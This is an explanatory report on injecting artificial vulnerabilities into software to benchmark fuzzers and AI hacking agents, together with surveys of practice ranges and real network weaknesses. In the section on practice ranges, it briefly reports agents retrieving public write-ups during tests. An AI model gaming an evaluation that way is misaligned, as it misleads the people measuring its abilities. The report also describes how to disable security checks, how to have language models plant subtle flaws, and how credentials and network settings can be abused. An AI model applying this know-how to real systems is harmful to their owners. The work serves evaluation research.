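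LAVA bugs with these triggers still come with a crashing input, but another type, called *coverage bugs*, does not. LAVA places coverage bugs just beyond the code that a set of known inputs reaches. They need no special value, so any input that reaches one causes a crash, but there may be no such input. Bundt and colleagues used a JPEG decoder with 97 coverage bugs, and all their experiments together found one. We can't tell from that result whether the fuzzers were poor or most of the other 96 bugs were impossible to trigger.

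Another tool, Apocalypse, adds a system of conditions that each move the program from one state to another, with the failure in the last state (Zhang, Patterson and colleagues, *FixReverter*, 2022). In the toy program, one part of the file might have to put the program into the right state before another part could make `memcpy` fail. This imitates organic bugs that depend on a sequence of events, but the conditions have nothing to do with reading pictures. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues consider neither LAVA's nor Apocalypse's additions realistic. Bundt and colleagues included one program with four Apocalypse bugs in their experiments, after confirming that each bug had an input that triggered it. The fuzzers found all four.

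### Removing a safeguard

A tool can also create a bug by weakening code that keeps a program safe. *EvilCoder* (Pewny and Holz, 2020; first presented in 2016) describes a tool that traces the data in a risky operation back to something a user controls, then finds and disables the checks along the way.

In the toy program, EvilCoder would start from the `size` that `memcpy` receives, trace it back to the file, and find the check that rejects sizes above 64. It could delete the check, raise the limit to 128, or move the check after the copying. It could also add a second condition that is never true, so the check stays in the code but never takes effect. Liu and colleagues did much the same thing by hand when they deleted the code that checks file paths in WordPress.

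A bug of this kind can be far easier to trigger than LAVA's. If EvilCoder deleted the size check, any size above 64 would cause an overflow. A fuzzer that replaced `size` in a valid picture with a random number would almost certainly trigger the bug on its first attempt. LAVA's bug in the same line requires one value out of 4.3 billion. Ordinary pictures would trigger neither bug, so a tester who checked only that the program still worked normally would not notice the difference.

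EvilCoder doesn't produce an input that triggers the bug. Pewny and Holz argue that a check would be unnecessary if no dangerous value could reach it, but they accept that overly cautious programmers may add unnecessary checks. For example, if another function already rejects large pictures before calling `load`, deleting the second check would do nothing. To show that EvilCoder could create exploitable bugs, they applied it to libpng, a library for reading PNG images. The tool disabled the check added to fix a 2004 vulnerability, along with another check on the same data, restoring a flaw known to be exploitable.

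Zhang and colleagues based their tool, FixReverter, on how programmers had fixed vulnerabilities. They spent about ten minutes on each of 814 CVEs and found three common patterns, which together covered 170 of them. The most common pattern, with 155 CVEs, was adding a check that makes the program stop what it is doing if a value is bad, like the checks in the toy program. The other two were adding a condition to an existing check and adding a line that corrects a bad value, for example by reducing an excessive size to 64.

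FixReverter searches a program for code that matches one of these patterns. It undoes the code if analysis suggests that the program can reach it and that a bad value could then affect a memory access. This code may never have been a fix, since the programmer might have included the check from the start. A programmer could therefore plausibly have made the resulting bug, though perhaps nobody did.

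Zhang and colleagues put nearly 8,000 such bugs into ten programs. Five fuzzers triggered 219 that could each cause a crash alone, and found 221 combinations of bugs that caused crashes only together. The 219 are less than 3% of the total, but this share is not comparable to the 2% for LAVA-M, where every bug had a known trigger. FixReverter analyzes the code without running it and overestimates what inputs can reach, so an unknown number of the remaining bugs may be impossible to trigger.

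### Putting old bugs back

Magma puts historical bugs into current versions of programs and keeps more of the original mistake. The 2020 version contained 118 bugs in seven programs and libraries, including PHP and the database software SQLite. The bugs cover 11 categories of weakness, whereas those in LAVA-M cover only one.

Hazimeh and colleagues did this by hand because the fixes were often complicated. For 34% of the bugs, the fix extended beyond a single block of code, function or module, which makes it harder to undo than a fix that adds one check. They also used discussions in bug reports to work out exactly what triggered each bug. Two undergraduates with no background in security added more than 60 bugs in one semester, so the work did not require experts.

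Later changes to the programs may have made some of the bugs impossible to trigger. In 2020 the researchers had triggering inputs for only 45% of the bugs, taken from bug reports or found by fuzzers. They recommended using only these bugs to measure a fuzzer's performance with confidence. But this selection favours bugs that fuzzers can find, because fuzzers supplied some of the inputs.

Hazimeh and colleagues wrote Magma's probes to record, without branching, whether an input had triggered the bug. Many fuzzers try to reach as many branches of a program as possible, so an ordinary `if` statement in a probe would give them a new branch to work towards.

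### Injection by language models

Language models can make changes that are hard to specify as fixed patterns. *AVIATOR* (2025) describes a series of language-model agents that add a chosen type of weakness to a sound function. One agent identifies what prevents the weakness, much as EvilCoder looks for checks. Another makes the change, guided by real examples of that type. Such a system could cover many more types of weakness than LAVA, but it still needs a separate way to confirm that each flaw works.

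One way to check injected bugs is to reuse tests for known vulnerabilities. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses flaws that Garg and colleagues had made with CodeBERT, a language model for code. CodeBERT generated thousands of candidate flaws in Java programs, and the researchers validated them with tests that demonstrate real CVEs. The validated flaws covered 15 CVEs. One of the artificial flaws alters a condition so that an earlier fix for an infinite loop no longer works. The validated flaws have a proven trigger, but the method works only where somebody has already written a suitable test.

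In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) produced a much larger collection of about 16,000 files in four programming languages. They gave the model Qwen2.5-32B real source files and asked it which of 25 common weaknesses it could plausibly add. They then told it to rewrite each file with one, three, five or nine weaknesses, making the changes subtle and leaving no comments that would reveal them. Their method doesn't include running the altered programs, so it offers a weaker guarantee that the flaws work.

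This makes their results hard to interpret. Llama-3.3-70B, another language model, identified 94% of the weaknesses in C files meant to contain one weakness, but only 46% in files meant to contain nine. The researchers concluded that models stop looking after finding a few problems. But Qwen may also have failed more often to add all the weaknesses when asked for nine, and Llama would then have lost marks for missing flaws that weren't there. *Willing but Unable* (2026), a preliminary study of adding vulnerabilities to safe code, found that success depended strongly on the model's capacity.

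### Traces of the injection

Most of these tools were designed to test fuzzers, which usually run a program without understanding its source code. An AI agent that reads the code can notice clues that a fuzzer would miss. Bundt and colleagues warn that injected bugs may have obviously machine-made variable names or move data in ways that don't fit the rest of the program. The table lists the most likely traces of each method.

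| Method | Is there a known trigger? | Likely traces in the source code |
|---|---|---|
| LAVA, 2016 version | Yes | Calls to `lava_set` and `lava_get`, comparisons with odd constants |
| LAVA, data-flow mode and three-value triggers | Yes | Unneeded function arguments, pointless arithmetic |
| Apocalypse | For the four bugs that Bundt and colleagues used | Conditions unrelated to the program's purpose |
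| EvilCoder | No | A missing check, or one that can never take effect |
| FixReverter | Only for bugs that a fuzzer has triggered | A missing check, with code that records when it would have applied |
| Magma | For 45% of bugs in 2020 | A probe beside each bug |
| Language models | Depends on the method | Revealing comments, a sudden change of style |

Some of these traces are easy to remove. A tester can rename LAVA's helper functions. Magma's probes call `magma_log`, a function that records whether an input has triggered a bug, so an agent could look for bugs by searching the original source code for those calls. A tester can prevent this by deleting the probes from the copy the agent reads and keeping them in the program used for scoring.

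Changes in style are harder to remove. If a language model rewrites one function in a large program, the new function may differ from those around it in spacing, names or error handling. Telling the model to be subtle may not prevent this. The tester could also have the same model rewrite some sound functions, so that style no longer indicates which ones are vulnerable, but each rewrite might add or remove other bugs.

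Even an injected bug that looks natural is easy to find if the agent can download the official version of the program and compare it with the modified one. The differences would include every injected bug, whichever tool made it. This comparison would not help an agent attacking an organisation that runs the unmodified program, because the official version would contain the same bugs.

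## Experiments comparing injected bugs with organic ones

In work first presented in June 2021, Bundt and colleagues ran a large set of fuzzers on programs that contained both injected and organic bugs. The fuzzers found most of the injected bugs and none of the organic ones. But the experiment's setup hid many of the organic bugs, and years of earlier testing had probably removed the easy ones, so the result doesn't show that organic bugs in general are that much harder to find.

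### Eight fuzzers on 20 programs

Bundt and colleagues used 20 targets. Four were the LAVA-M programs, and the other 16 came from Rode0day, a recurring contest to find injected bugs. Each round of the contest uses new targets, so contestants can't tune their tools to bugs they have already seen. The 16 Rode0day targets were based on ten programs, ranging from a 682-line program that reads mathematical expressions to the database software SQLite, which has about 160,000 lines. LAVA had injected most of the bugs in these 16 targets, but one target had bugs from Apocalypse, one had coverage bugs, and one had bugs added by hand.

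The researchers ran eight fuzzers. One, AFL, makes random changes to sample files and keeps any changed file that reaches new code. Another, QSYM, works alongside AFL and uses symbolic execution to get past conditions that random changes rarely satisfy. Most runs lasted 24 hours, but some lasted seven or 28 days. The 5,323 runs took 733,000 CPU-hours, or about 84 CPU-years. The seven-day and 28-day runs accounted for nearly two-thirds of that time.

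Excluding the coverage bugs, the Rode0day targets had 881 injected bugs. Together, the fuzzers found 827 of them (94%). In nine of the 16 targets, they found every injected bug.

The fuzzers also found many of the injected bugs quickly. The median time to find a bug was about 60 seconds in the easier LAVA-M programs, about 240 seconds in the easier Rode0day targets, and about three hours in the harder Rode0day targets. Because three hours is well within an ordinary 24-hour run, the researchers concluded that the newer Rode0day bugs were not much harder than the LAVA-M ones. They recommended against using LAVA-M or the easier Rode0day targets to evaluate fuzzers.

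AFL's results show how much a score can depend on one setting. Many fuzzers accept a *dictionary*, a list of values to try inserting into the input. Bundt and colleagues made dictionaries by extracting the constants from each compiled program. In the 24-hour runs, AFL found 15 of 861 bugs without a dictionary and 655 with one. One of those constants usually triggers a LAVA bug, but organic bugs rarely depend on a single constant, so the higher score is weak evidence of how many organic bugs AFL would find with the same help.

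The triggers that combine three values from the input were supposed to prevent this, but fuzzers could get around them. One bug in `tcpdump`, a program for analysing network traffic, requires xy − z to equal a constant C. Several fuzzers simplified the condition by setting two of the values to 0 or 1. If y is 1 and z is 0, for example, the condition becomes x = C, and copying the constant into the file works again. Angora, which tracks how input bytes move through the program, needed a median of about 100 seconds to find this bug, and QSYM needed about 2.2 hours. AFL found it only in the seven-day runs, after a median of about three days.

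### No organic bugs in 84 processor-years

Three of the targets also contained organic bugs that other people had publicly reported. There were at least 50 of these, and somebody had published a triggering input for 35 of them. The table compares these organic bugs with the injected bugs in the same targets.

| Program | Injected bugs | Injected bugs found | Reported organic bugs | Organic bugs with a published trigger | Organic bugs found |
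|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `file` | 72 | 72 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| SQLite | 56 | 24 | 18 | 14 | 0 |
| `tcpdump` | 76 | 59 | 28 | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 204 | 155 | 50 | 35 | 0 |

The fuzzers found 155 of the 204 injected bugs (76%) and none of the organic ones. Error seeding would therefore have estimated zero organic bugs (0 × 204/155) in programs that had at least 50.

However, Bundt and colleagues give several reasons why the comparison was not fair. Detecting most of the organic bugs required AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory. Without it, a program may read a few bytes past the end of a buffer and keep running normally, so the fuzzer doesn't detect the error. The researchers left AddressSanitizer off because LAVA's bugs crash the program without it. A fuzzer could therefore have triggered some of the organic bugs without anyone knowing.

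All 17 `tcpdump` bugs with a published trigger are in code that runs only if the user starts the program with certain command-line options. The contest used other options, so no input file from any fuzzer could have reached these bugs.

The set-up could have revealed at most 16 of the 35 organic bugs with published triggers, because the 17 in `tcpdump` were unreachable and two of the four in `file` needed AddressSanitizer. Fourteen of those 16 are in SQLite, and some of them may also have needed AddressSanitizer, so the only bugs the set-up could clearly have revealed are the other two in `file`.

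Suppose the fuzzers had the same chance of finding each organic bug, independently of the others. If they had a fair opportunity to find all 50, the probability of finding none would be less than 5% unless that chance was below about 6%. If they had a fair opportunity to find only 16, the threshold rises to about 17%, and for two bugs it is about 78%. On the strictest count, two bugs, the organic results alone are consistent with a success rate about as high as the 76% for injected bugs.

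The results for `file` are more telling, because the fuzzers found all 72 injected bugs and missed both organic bugs that they could have detected. Bundt and colleagues mention a later experiment on FuzzBench, Google's service for comparing fuzzers, in which greatly improved versions of two of the same fuzzers found three of the four organic bugs in `file`. They did so only occasionally, and neither found more than one in a 24-hour run. QSYM, by comparison, typically found 69 of the 72 injected bugs in a run. The organic bugs in `file` could therefore be found, but they were much harder to find than the injected ones.

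The researchers describe the injected bugs as easier by median discovery time, but they had no median for the organic bugs, because a bug that isn't found has no discovery time. For any organic bugs the fuzzers could have detected, the experiment shows only that the fuzzers needed more time than they were given.

### What years of testing leave behind

These organic bugs were also an unusual selection. Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which continuously fuzzes open-source software, had been testing `file` for years, so developers had presumably fixed the bugs that fuzzers find easily, leaving the harder ones. Nobody had removed the easy bugs from the injected set.

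A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose programmers leave 100 organic bugs in a program. Ninety are easy, with a 90% chance that a fuzzing campaign finds each one, and ten are hard, with a 1% chance. The first campaign would find about 81 bugs. If the developers fixed those, ran a second campaign, and fixed what it found, about 10 of the 11 remaining bugs would be hard. A third campaign would find only about 8.5% of the remaining bugs, compared with 81% in the first, even though the fuzzer and the programmers were the same.

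A tester who injected new bugs before the third campaign would be comparing them with organic bugs that the first two campaigns had missed, and might wrongly conclude that organic bugs are naturally much harder to find. The same injected bugs might look realistic, or even too hard, next to the organic bugs in a program that nobody had ever fuzzed. This matters for intrusion tests because a real network may run both kinds of software, such as a heavily tested web server and an obscure administration tool that few people have examined.

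Bundt and colleagues note that academic fuzzers had originally discovered the organic bugs in SQLite and `file`. The fuzzer that found the SQLite bugs was designed specifically to test database systems. The survivors were therefore hard for the general-purpose fuzzers in the experiment, but not for every fuzzer.

### Where the bugs were

Bundt and colleagues thought the difference was mainly due to where the bugs were. They recorded which *basic blocks* (stretches of code without a branch) ran in each program when the published inputs triggered the organic bugs, and checked whether any fuzzer had reached those blocks. In SQLite, the fuzzers had missed 34% of them (3,507 of 10,454) in all of the experiments, and had probably not come close to reaching most of the organic bugs. In `file`, they had missed only 13 of 1,831 blocks.

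The researchers then measured how far each injected bug was from its program's *main path*, the set of jumps between blocks that the fuzzers reached within a median time of one hour. Of the 204 injected bugs, 172 were on the main path or one jump away from it, including all 72 in `file`. To reach the two detectable organic bugs in `file`, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions not on the main path.

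The fuzzers started from sample files, and LAVA injects bugs only along the paths that such files take. The fuzzers therefore began close to most of the injected bugs and only had to satisfy their triggers. New code gets much harder to reach the farther it is from code that a fuzzer has already explored, so organic bugs elsewhere in the program can take far longer to find.

The evidence about organic bugs is thin because the comparison of distances includes only two, both of which had survived years of fuzzing. But the injected bugs also support the explanation, since location seems to matter even among bugs made by the same tool. SQLite had the injected bugs furthest from the main path, up to about 200 jumps away, and the fuzzers did worst on it, missing 32 of 56.

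Distance can't be the whole explanation. In `file`, the fuzzers had reached over 99% of the blocks they needed, but they failed because they could not satisfy some string comparisons. A bug can be close to familiar code and still be hard to reach if the condition in front of it is hard to satisfy.

### Reasons to keep using injected bugs

Bundt and colleagues did not recommend giving up injected bugs, which are still an easy source of ground truth. Their experiments also showed useful differences between fuzzers, such as the advantage of adding symbolic execution. QSYM, which uses it, found the most bugs in ten of the 16 Rode0day targets.

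When researchers have no injected or known bugs to count, they often count crashes instead, which can be very misleading. For *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, George Klees and four colleagues fuzzed `cxxfilt`, a small program that decodes names in compiled software. They collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's method treats as distinct, but nine fixes to the program dealt with all of them. A fuzzer that produced twice as many "unique" crashes might therefore have found no more bugs.

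Organic bugs are more realistic than injected ones, but they don't always give a tester a reliable count. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed how researchers evaluate fuzzers and looked up 339 CVEs that 35 papers had claimed as discoveries. Developers had acknowledged only 43% of them. Another 11% were invalid, for example because they duplicated earlier reports, and the projects had ignored 20%. Most of the rest were still hidden from the public, so the team couldn't assess them.

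Klees and his colleagues had nevertheless warned in 2018 that success on artificial bugs might not carry over to real programs. Besides LAVA-M, they discussed the 296 programs that DARPA had commissioned for its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automatic hacking systems. These programs averaged only 1,774 lines of code and were written specifically to be insecure. The researchers knew of no independent study of how realistic either collection was. They preferred real programs with known bugs but noted that collections of these can be unrepresentative. For example, the bugs in Google's Fuzzer Test Suite were mostly meant to be found within seconds or minutes.

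They also worried that developers would tune their fuzzers to whichever collection became standard. They suggested combining a fixed set of programs with a set that changes regularly, perhaps through a contest like Rode0day, but noted that a tool could still adapt to the injection method even if every program was new. For example, AFL later succeeded with a dictionary of constants, a technique that suits one injection method.

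Bundt and colleagues proposed that triggers should depend on calculations with bytes from different parts of the input, as they often do in organic bugs, and that neither copying constants nor splitting comparisons should be enough to satisfy them. They also proposed that injection tools should place bugs further from the code that sample files reach. This is difficult because a tool that picks a place at random can't guarantee that any input will trigger the bug. The tool could check this with symbolic execution, but then it would only inject bugs that symbolic execution can reach, which would favour fuzzers that use the same technique.

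The researchers also suggested using injected bugs to find out exactly where particular fuzzers fail. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2019) had already tried something similar in *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing*, generating programs in which they could vary the number of fixed values, paths or checksums that made a bug hard to reach. AFLFast, a faster version of AFL, found fewer bugs than AFL in some of these programs. Because they controlled the obstacles, they could trace this to a state in which AFLFast stopped producing new inputs, and they fixed it. Bugs used this way don't need to look like programmers' mistakes, and their artificial simplicity helps.

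Fuzzing researchers have since turned further against using injected bugs to score tools. Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that 26 had used LAVA-M. In 2024 they described LAVA-M as widely considered flawed and reported that experts generally no longer recommended artificial injection for evaluations. They didn't repeat the comparison of organic and injected bugs in the same programs.

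### Random changes as substitutes for real mistakes

Software engineers have studied the same question in *mutation analysis*, a method for judging how thorough a set of tests is. They make many small changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than or equal to" or deleting a function call, and see how many *mutations* the tests detect. The method assumes that programmers' mistakes are usually small departures from correct code, and that tests which detect simple faults will usually also detect more complicated faults that contain them.

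*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in support of the method, including the 2005 experiment by Andrews and colleagues and *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (René Just and colleagues, 2014). These studies found that tests that detect more mutations also tend to detect more real faults. Mutations are therefore useful for comparing tests, but a test will not necessarily detect the same percentage of mutations and real faults.

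Görz and colleagues applied the method to fuzzers. They made 141,278 mutations in seven sets of tests on open-source software and tested four fuzzers on them. The best, AFL++, detected only 8.8% of the mutations. The fuzzers still ranked largely as they had in earlier research.

By contrast, fuzzers found 94% of ordinary injected bugs in the Rode0day targets. The method of injection explains much of the difference. Görz and colleagues made changes throughout the programs, without LAVA's guarantee that some input reaches each bug and causes a crash. AFL++ never ran the code containing 69% of the mutations. The researchers also examined 100 mutations that fuzzers had failed to detect in 24-hour runs. Eleven didn't change the program's behaviour, 84 changed it but were unlikely to cause a crash that a fuzzer would notice, and five could potentially cause one.

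Injected bugs can be much easier or much harder to detect than organic ones, depending on how they are made, so an average over all injected bugs would mean very little.

The researchers also checked whether their mutations resembled real vulnerabilities. They looked at the fixes for 100 recent CVEs and found that in 71 cases, at least one of their mutation types would bring the vulnerability back. This suggests that small changes can reproduce a large share of real vulnerabilities, but not that the copies are as hard to find as the originals.

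For example, many fixes add a check that rejects bad input. A mutation that reverses the check makes the program accept bad input again but also reject good input. Görz and colleagues count this among the 71 because the vulnerability has returned. But ordinary users would notice immediately that the program no longer worked, whereas the original vulnerability could go unnoticed for years. FixReverter would undo the check without making the program reject good input, which is closer to the programmer's original mistake.

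Görz and colleagues argue against copying past fixes too closely, though. A collection of reversed fixes tests whether a fuzzer can find the kinds of bugs people have already found, while random mutations also include kinds nobody has thought to look for. Testers who want realistic bugs may therefore need a different collection from those who want to avoid the biases of past discoveries.

### Detectors trained on artificial code

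Fuzzers run programs, but other tools look for vulnerabilities in the source code. Before general-purpose language models became good at this, researchers trained smaller neural networks to do it, often on artificial examples. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested four of these detectors, whose reported accuracies reached 95%.

Some of the training examples were very simple, such as a short function that moves a pointer along a piece of text and then tries to free the memory from the wrong starting point. The researchers contrast it with a 2020 vulnerability in `pppd`, a Linux program for network connections. A length check in `pppd` compared the wrong quantities, so an attacker could overflow a buffer. The fix was simple, but spotting the mistake required understanding what several variables meant and how they were related.

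Chakraborty and colleagues collected real code from the Chromium browser and the Debian operating system, using the projects' own records to identify the vulnerable functions. They also used an existing collection from two other projects. On real code, the detectors' performance fell by an average of about 73%. Retraining them on real code helped somewhat, but they still performed about 54% below the published results.

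The vulnerability detector VulDeePecker had a reported *precision* of 86.9%, meaning that 86.9% of the code it flagged was vulnerable. On real code, its precision was 11.1%, and retraining raised it to 17.7%.

A detector's precision can fall partly because a smaller share of the code in the test is vulnerable. Suppose a detector flags 90% of vulnerable functions and 10% of sound ones. If half the functions are vulnerable, its precision is 90%. If only 5% are, it correctly flags 4.5 functions in every 100 and wrongly flags 9.5, so its precision drops to 32% even though the vulnerabilities are no harder to detect. Vulnerable functions are rare in real code, as Chakraborty and colleagues point out, so a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and sound functions greatly overstates precision.

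More seriously, they also found that the detectors often relied on features unrelated to the vulnerability, such as the names of particular variables or functions. Up to 68% of the examples in the data were duplicates, so a detector could score well by memorising code from its training. Both problems would raise a detector's score on artificial code without making it better at recognising real mistakes.

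*Learning to map source code to software vulnerability using code-as-a-graph* (2020) reports an even sharper fall, from almost perfect scores on one artificial collection to roughly chance on the Draper collection. But Draper may exaggerate the difference. Its functions come from real projects, but its labels come from automatic analysis tools, which Chakraborty and colleagues criticise for producing many false alarms. A detector that correctly judged a function to be safe could be scored as wrong because of a false label.

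Later researchers tried to make the tests more realistic. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) criticises earlier collections of real code for taking functions only from vulnerability-related changes, whereas someone using a detector would scan a whole project. Some collections also labelled the same function as vulnerable in one place and not in another. The researchers built a new collection, Real-Vul, to address both problems and used it to re-evaluate four detectors. A literature review, *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025), still described poor performance on real code as a major challenge, although its figures came from the 2020 experiment.

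### From fuzzers to AI agents

Most of this evidence is about tools that work very differently from today's AI agents, so the measured gaps don't carry over directly. An agent that can read the source code doesn't have to guess LAVA's trigger value, because it can see the comparison and write the required four bytes into a file. The LAVA bugs that were hardest for simple fuzzers may therefore be among the easiest for an agent.

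A bug's location may also matter less for an agent. A fuzzer has to reach a distant part of the program before it can find a bug there, while an agent can open that part of the source code immediately. The agent still needs an input that reaches the bug, but it can try to work out the conditions by reading the code. A text comparison like those that stopped the fuzzers in `file` might then be a minor obstacle. The agent may have more difficulty understanding how several functions are supposed to work together, as in the `pppd` example.

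Bugs that remain after years of fuzzing are hard for fuzzers to find, but some may be easy for an agent with different strengths. Such an agent could do better on organic bugs than the fuzzing experiments suggest. Its advantage would shrink as developers used agents to find and fix those bugs, leaving the ones that are hard for agents too.

The problems with detectors trained on artificial code are more likely to carry over to AI agents, because language models also learn from the text of programs. Hiding the traces of injection would help, but testers also need enough code without vulnerabilities to measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

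Several of the mistakes in the 2021 comparison would distort a test of agents just as much. If the tester starts a program with options that disable the vulnerable code, no agent can exploit the bug. If the scoring recognises only crashes, the agent gets no credit for exploiting an organic bug that lets it read private data without a crash. Before comparing success rates on the two kinds of bug, the tester would have to confirm that a known attack on each bug works and that the scoring detects it.

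An agent that attacks a network may not have the source code. If the target is an organisation's private software, the agent can only send requests and study the replies, so it may have to search much as a fuzzer does. If the organisation uses public software, the agent can identify the version and read the code elsewhere. The same agent could therefore have very different success rates on two equally flawed services.

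The experiments also cover only a small part of an intrusion. The fuzzers had to trigger a bug, usually by crashing a program, whereas an intruder has to turn the bug into useful access. Nobody injected a reused password, an exposed key or a careless permission into these programs, so the results can't show whether planting such weaknesses makes them easier or harder.

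## What test machines contain and what surveys find in real networks

The bug-injection experiments covered only flaws in programs, but practice machines also contain bad passwords and insecure settings. Surveys find many of the same types of weakness in real networks, which differ from practice machines mainly in how densely the weaknesses occur, how long they have been there and what surrounds them.

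### Practice machines and labs

Metasploitable 2 is a Linux machine that the security company Rapid7 publishes for people learning to use its attack toolkit, Metasploit. It runs old programs with known flaws, including a file-transfer server with a backdoor that someone had added to the official download. It also has a user called "msfadmin" whose password is "msfadmin". Most of these weaknesses don't depend on one another, so a learner can try them in any order.

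Other practice environments have different layouts. VulnHub offers whole machines, mostly built by volunteers. The similarly named Vulhub is a collection of *containers*, small packages that each run one program separately from the rest of the computer. The company Hack The Box hosts practice machines online. Game of Active Directory, from the security company Orange Cyberdefense, is a Windows lab named after Active Directory, the Microsoft software that many organisations use to manage accounts and machines.

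| Environment | What the builders plant | Number of weaknesses | Layout of the path | Public solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | Old programs with known flaws, default passwords, practice web applications | At least ten on one machine | Mostly side by side | Rapid7's guide and many walkthroughs |
| VulnHub machine | Often a flawed web page, a weak password and a careless permission | Usually a few | Usually a chain ending in root access | Many walkthroughs |
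| Hack The Box machine | Much the same | Usually a few | Usually a chain, with one secret text for an ordinary user and another for root | Mainly for retired machines |
| Vulhub container | An old program version with a known flaw | Usually one | One step | Instructions come with the container |
| Game of Active Directory | Careless Windows accounts, permissions and settings | Dozens of possible attack paths across five servers | Branching paths that often need several weaknesses | A partial map and walkthroughs |

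Hack The Box also offers larger labs, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes two of them. Dante has 15 machines and 27 secret texts to find, and P.O.O., a smaller Active Directory lab, has five secret texts. Users can't inspect the machines from the inside or install their own defensive agents on them, so testers have to count secret texts instead of weaknesses.

Public solutions can affect a test even if a model never saw them in training. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* lists retrieving write-ups among the behaviours observed in its agents. Blocking internet access can prevent this, but it doesn't remove solutions the model has already memorised.

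### How AI researchers use these machines

*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers about AI hacking agents, which used 18 test environments between them. Seven of the environments reused existing practice challenges, ten were new, and one combined two earlier benchmarks. Only two had agents attack a network of several machines, while the others gave them one machine at a time.

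Putting many weaknesses on one machine makes it hard to know what an agent can do. Happe and colleagues first tested language models on lin.security, a practice machine with several ways for an ordinary user to become root. The models kept choosing the same simple methods. The team later built a separate machine for each class of weakness, so a model could not avoid the harder classes.

It also makes the share of weaknesses an agent found hard to calculate. PenHeal, which presents an agent that finds weaknesses and suggests fixes, tests the agent on Metasploitable 2 and describes the classes of attack it counts. Happe and Cito point out that public walkthroughs include other classes, which invalidates the coverage figure. Game of Active Directory has 30 user accounts and no authoritative list of its planted weaknesses, so researchers can only count the machines and accounts that an agent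 takes over.

The ranges in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* show how much AI tests rely on practice material. The ten ranges contain 14 challenges. Four ranges come from VulnHub, four from the code-sharing site GitHub, and two from Docker Hub, a site for sharing containers. Four require guessing or reusing a password, among other techniques. Others require exploiting a web page or a faulty permission.

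Some of the ranges also contain puzzles that would be unusual in a real break-in. One requires the agent to decode text with every letter shifted 13 places through the alphabet. Another requires it to reverse-engineer an unfamiliar program and work out a custom message format. These tasks test useful skills, but an administrator would be unlikely to create them through carelessness.

None of the ten entries lists a technique specific to Windows. CAIBench runs its ranges in containers, and Happe and Cito say containers effectively rule out Windows targets. Without Windows, the ranges leave out a large part of what assessment teams work on in real organisations.

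Happe and Cito also distinguish security researchers, who take programs apart and write new exploits, from most penetration testers, who look for misconfigurations and exploit known flaws. Benchmarks based on hacking competitions test both kinds of work, so a high score might come from skills that an intruder rarely needs.

### What assessment teams find

Like CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) sends teams to look for weaknesses in other organisations' networks. NSA and CISA (2023) listed the ten misconfigurations that their teams found most often in large organisations. CISA's teams alone had assessed more than 1,000 *enclaves*, which are separately protected parts of networks. Many of the assessments involved Windows and Active Directory.

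The agencies use "misconfiguration" broadly enough to include poor patching, the only one of the ten entries on their list that is mainly about software flaws. Three entries concern logins: weak or exposed passwords, ways around normal login controls, and badly set up *multifactor authentication* (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. Another three concern default settings, excessive privileges and loose permissions on shared files. The last three are too little monitoring, too few barriers between parts of the network, and nothing to stop unknown programs from running.

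The same types of weakness appear on practice machines, but a real weakness often matters because of something elsewhere in the network. For example, the agencies describe office printers that still have the manufacturer's default password. A printer by itself is of little use to an intruder, but some organisations store a powerful network account on it so that staff can save scans to a shared drive. An intruder who gets into the printer can then use that account on other machines.

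Some weaknesses also need two careless settings at once. Windows can fall back on old methods of finding another computer by name, which let an intruder impersonate that computer and receive a user's login attempt. With this setting alone, the intruder might still have to crack an encrypted form of the password. If the organisation's file servers also accept unsigned messages, the intruder can pass the login attempt to one of them and get in without cracking the password.

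Passwords were often very weak. One team cracked more than 80% of the user passwords in an organisation's Active Directory in 12 hours. Teams also regularly found passwords in ordinary files on shared drives, including the passwords of administrators who controlled the whole Windows network. An agent with access to such a drive would need to search many files, but might not need advanced hacking skill.

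Many real networks aren't much better at noticing an intruder than test ranges, which testers often criticise for having no defenders. At one large organisation with well-developed security, staff failed to detect a team even when it deliberately made noise to provoke a response. The agencies also report that layered defences rarely restricted a team that had obtained a password. A range without monitoring may therefore resemble some of these networks fairly well, but not those with attentive defenders.

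The list is unranked and doesn't give a share for each weakness. CISA's yearly summaries are more systematic. CISA (2024) published findings from 143 assessments in several critical infrastructure sectors during the 2023 fiscal year. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, valid accounts were the main way in for the second year running. These included default administrator accounts and former employees' accounts that nobody had removed. The Record describes all 143 as tests of federal agencies, which doesn't match CISA's description.

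CISA's *Cyber Assessments* explains that the agency also assesses private organisations and state, local and tribal governments. Organisations that ask for an assessment may take security more seriously than others, or may already suspect a problem. Assessment teams find the weaknesses they know how to look for and may stop looking for ways in once they have a good one, so their results show what a skilled team can use but don't cover every weakness in a network.

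### How real intruders get in

Breach statistics give more numbers, but they cover a different group of organisations. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. The data come from almost 100 contributors, including police forces, insurers and companies that investigate break-ins. Intruders first got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, phishing in 16% and abusing login credentials in 13%. These figures exclude breaches caused by staff mistakes or insiders misusing their access.

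The shares of breaches attributed to vulnerabilities and credentials vary a lot between industries and years. Vulnerabilities accounted for 38% of breaches in manufacturing but 20% in healthcare. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* gives the previous year's overall shares as 20% for vulnerabilities and 22% for credentials, so vulnerabilities have since overtaken credentials.

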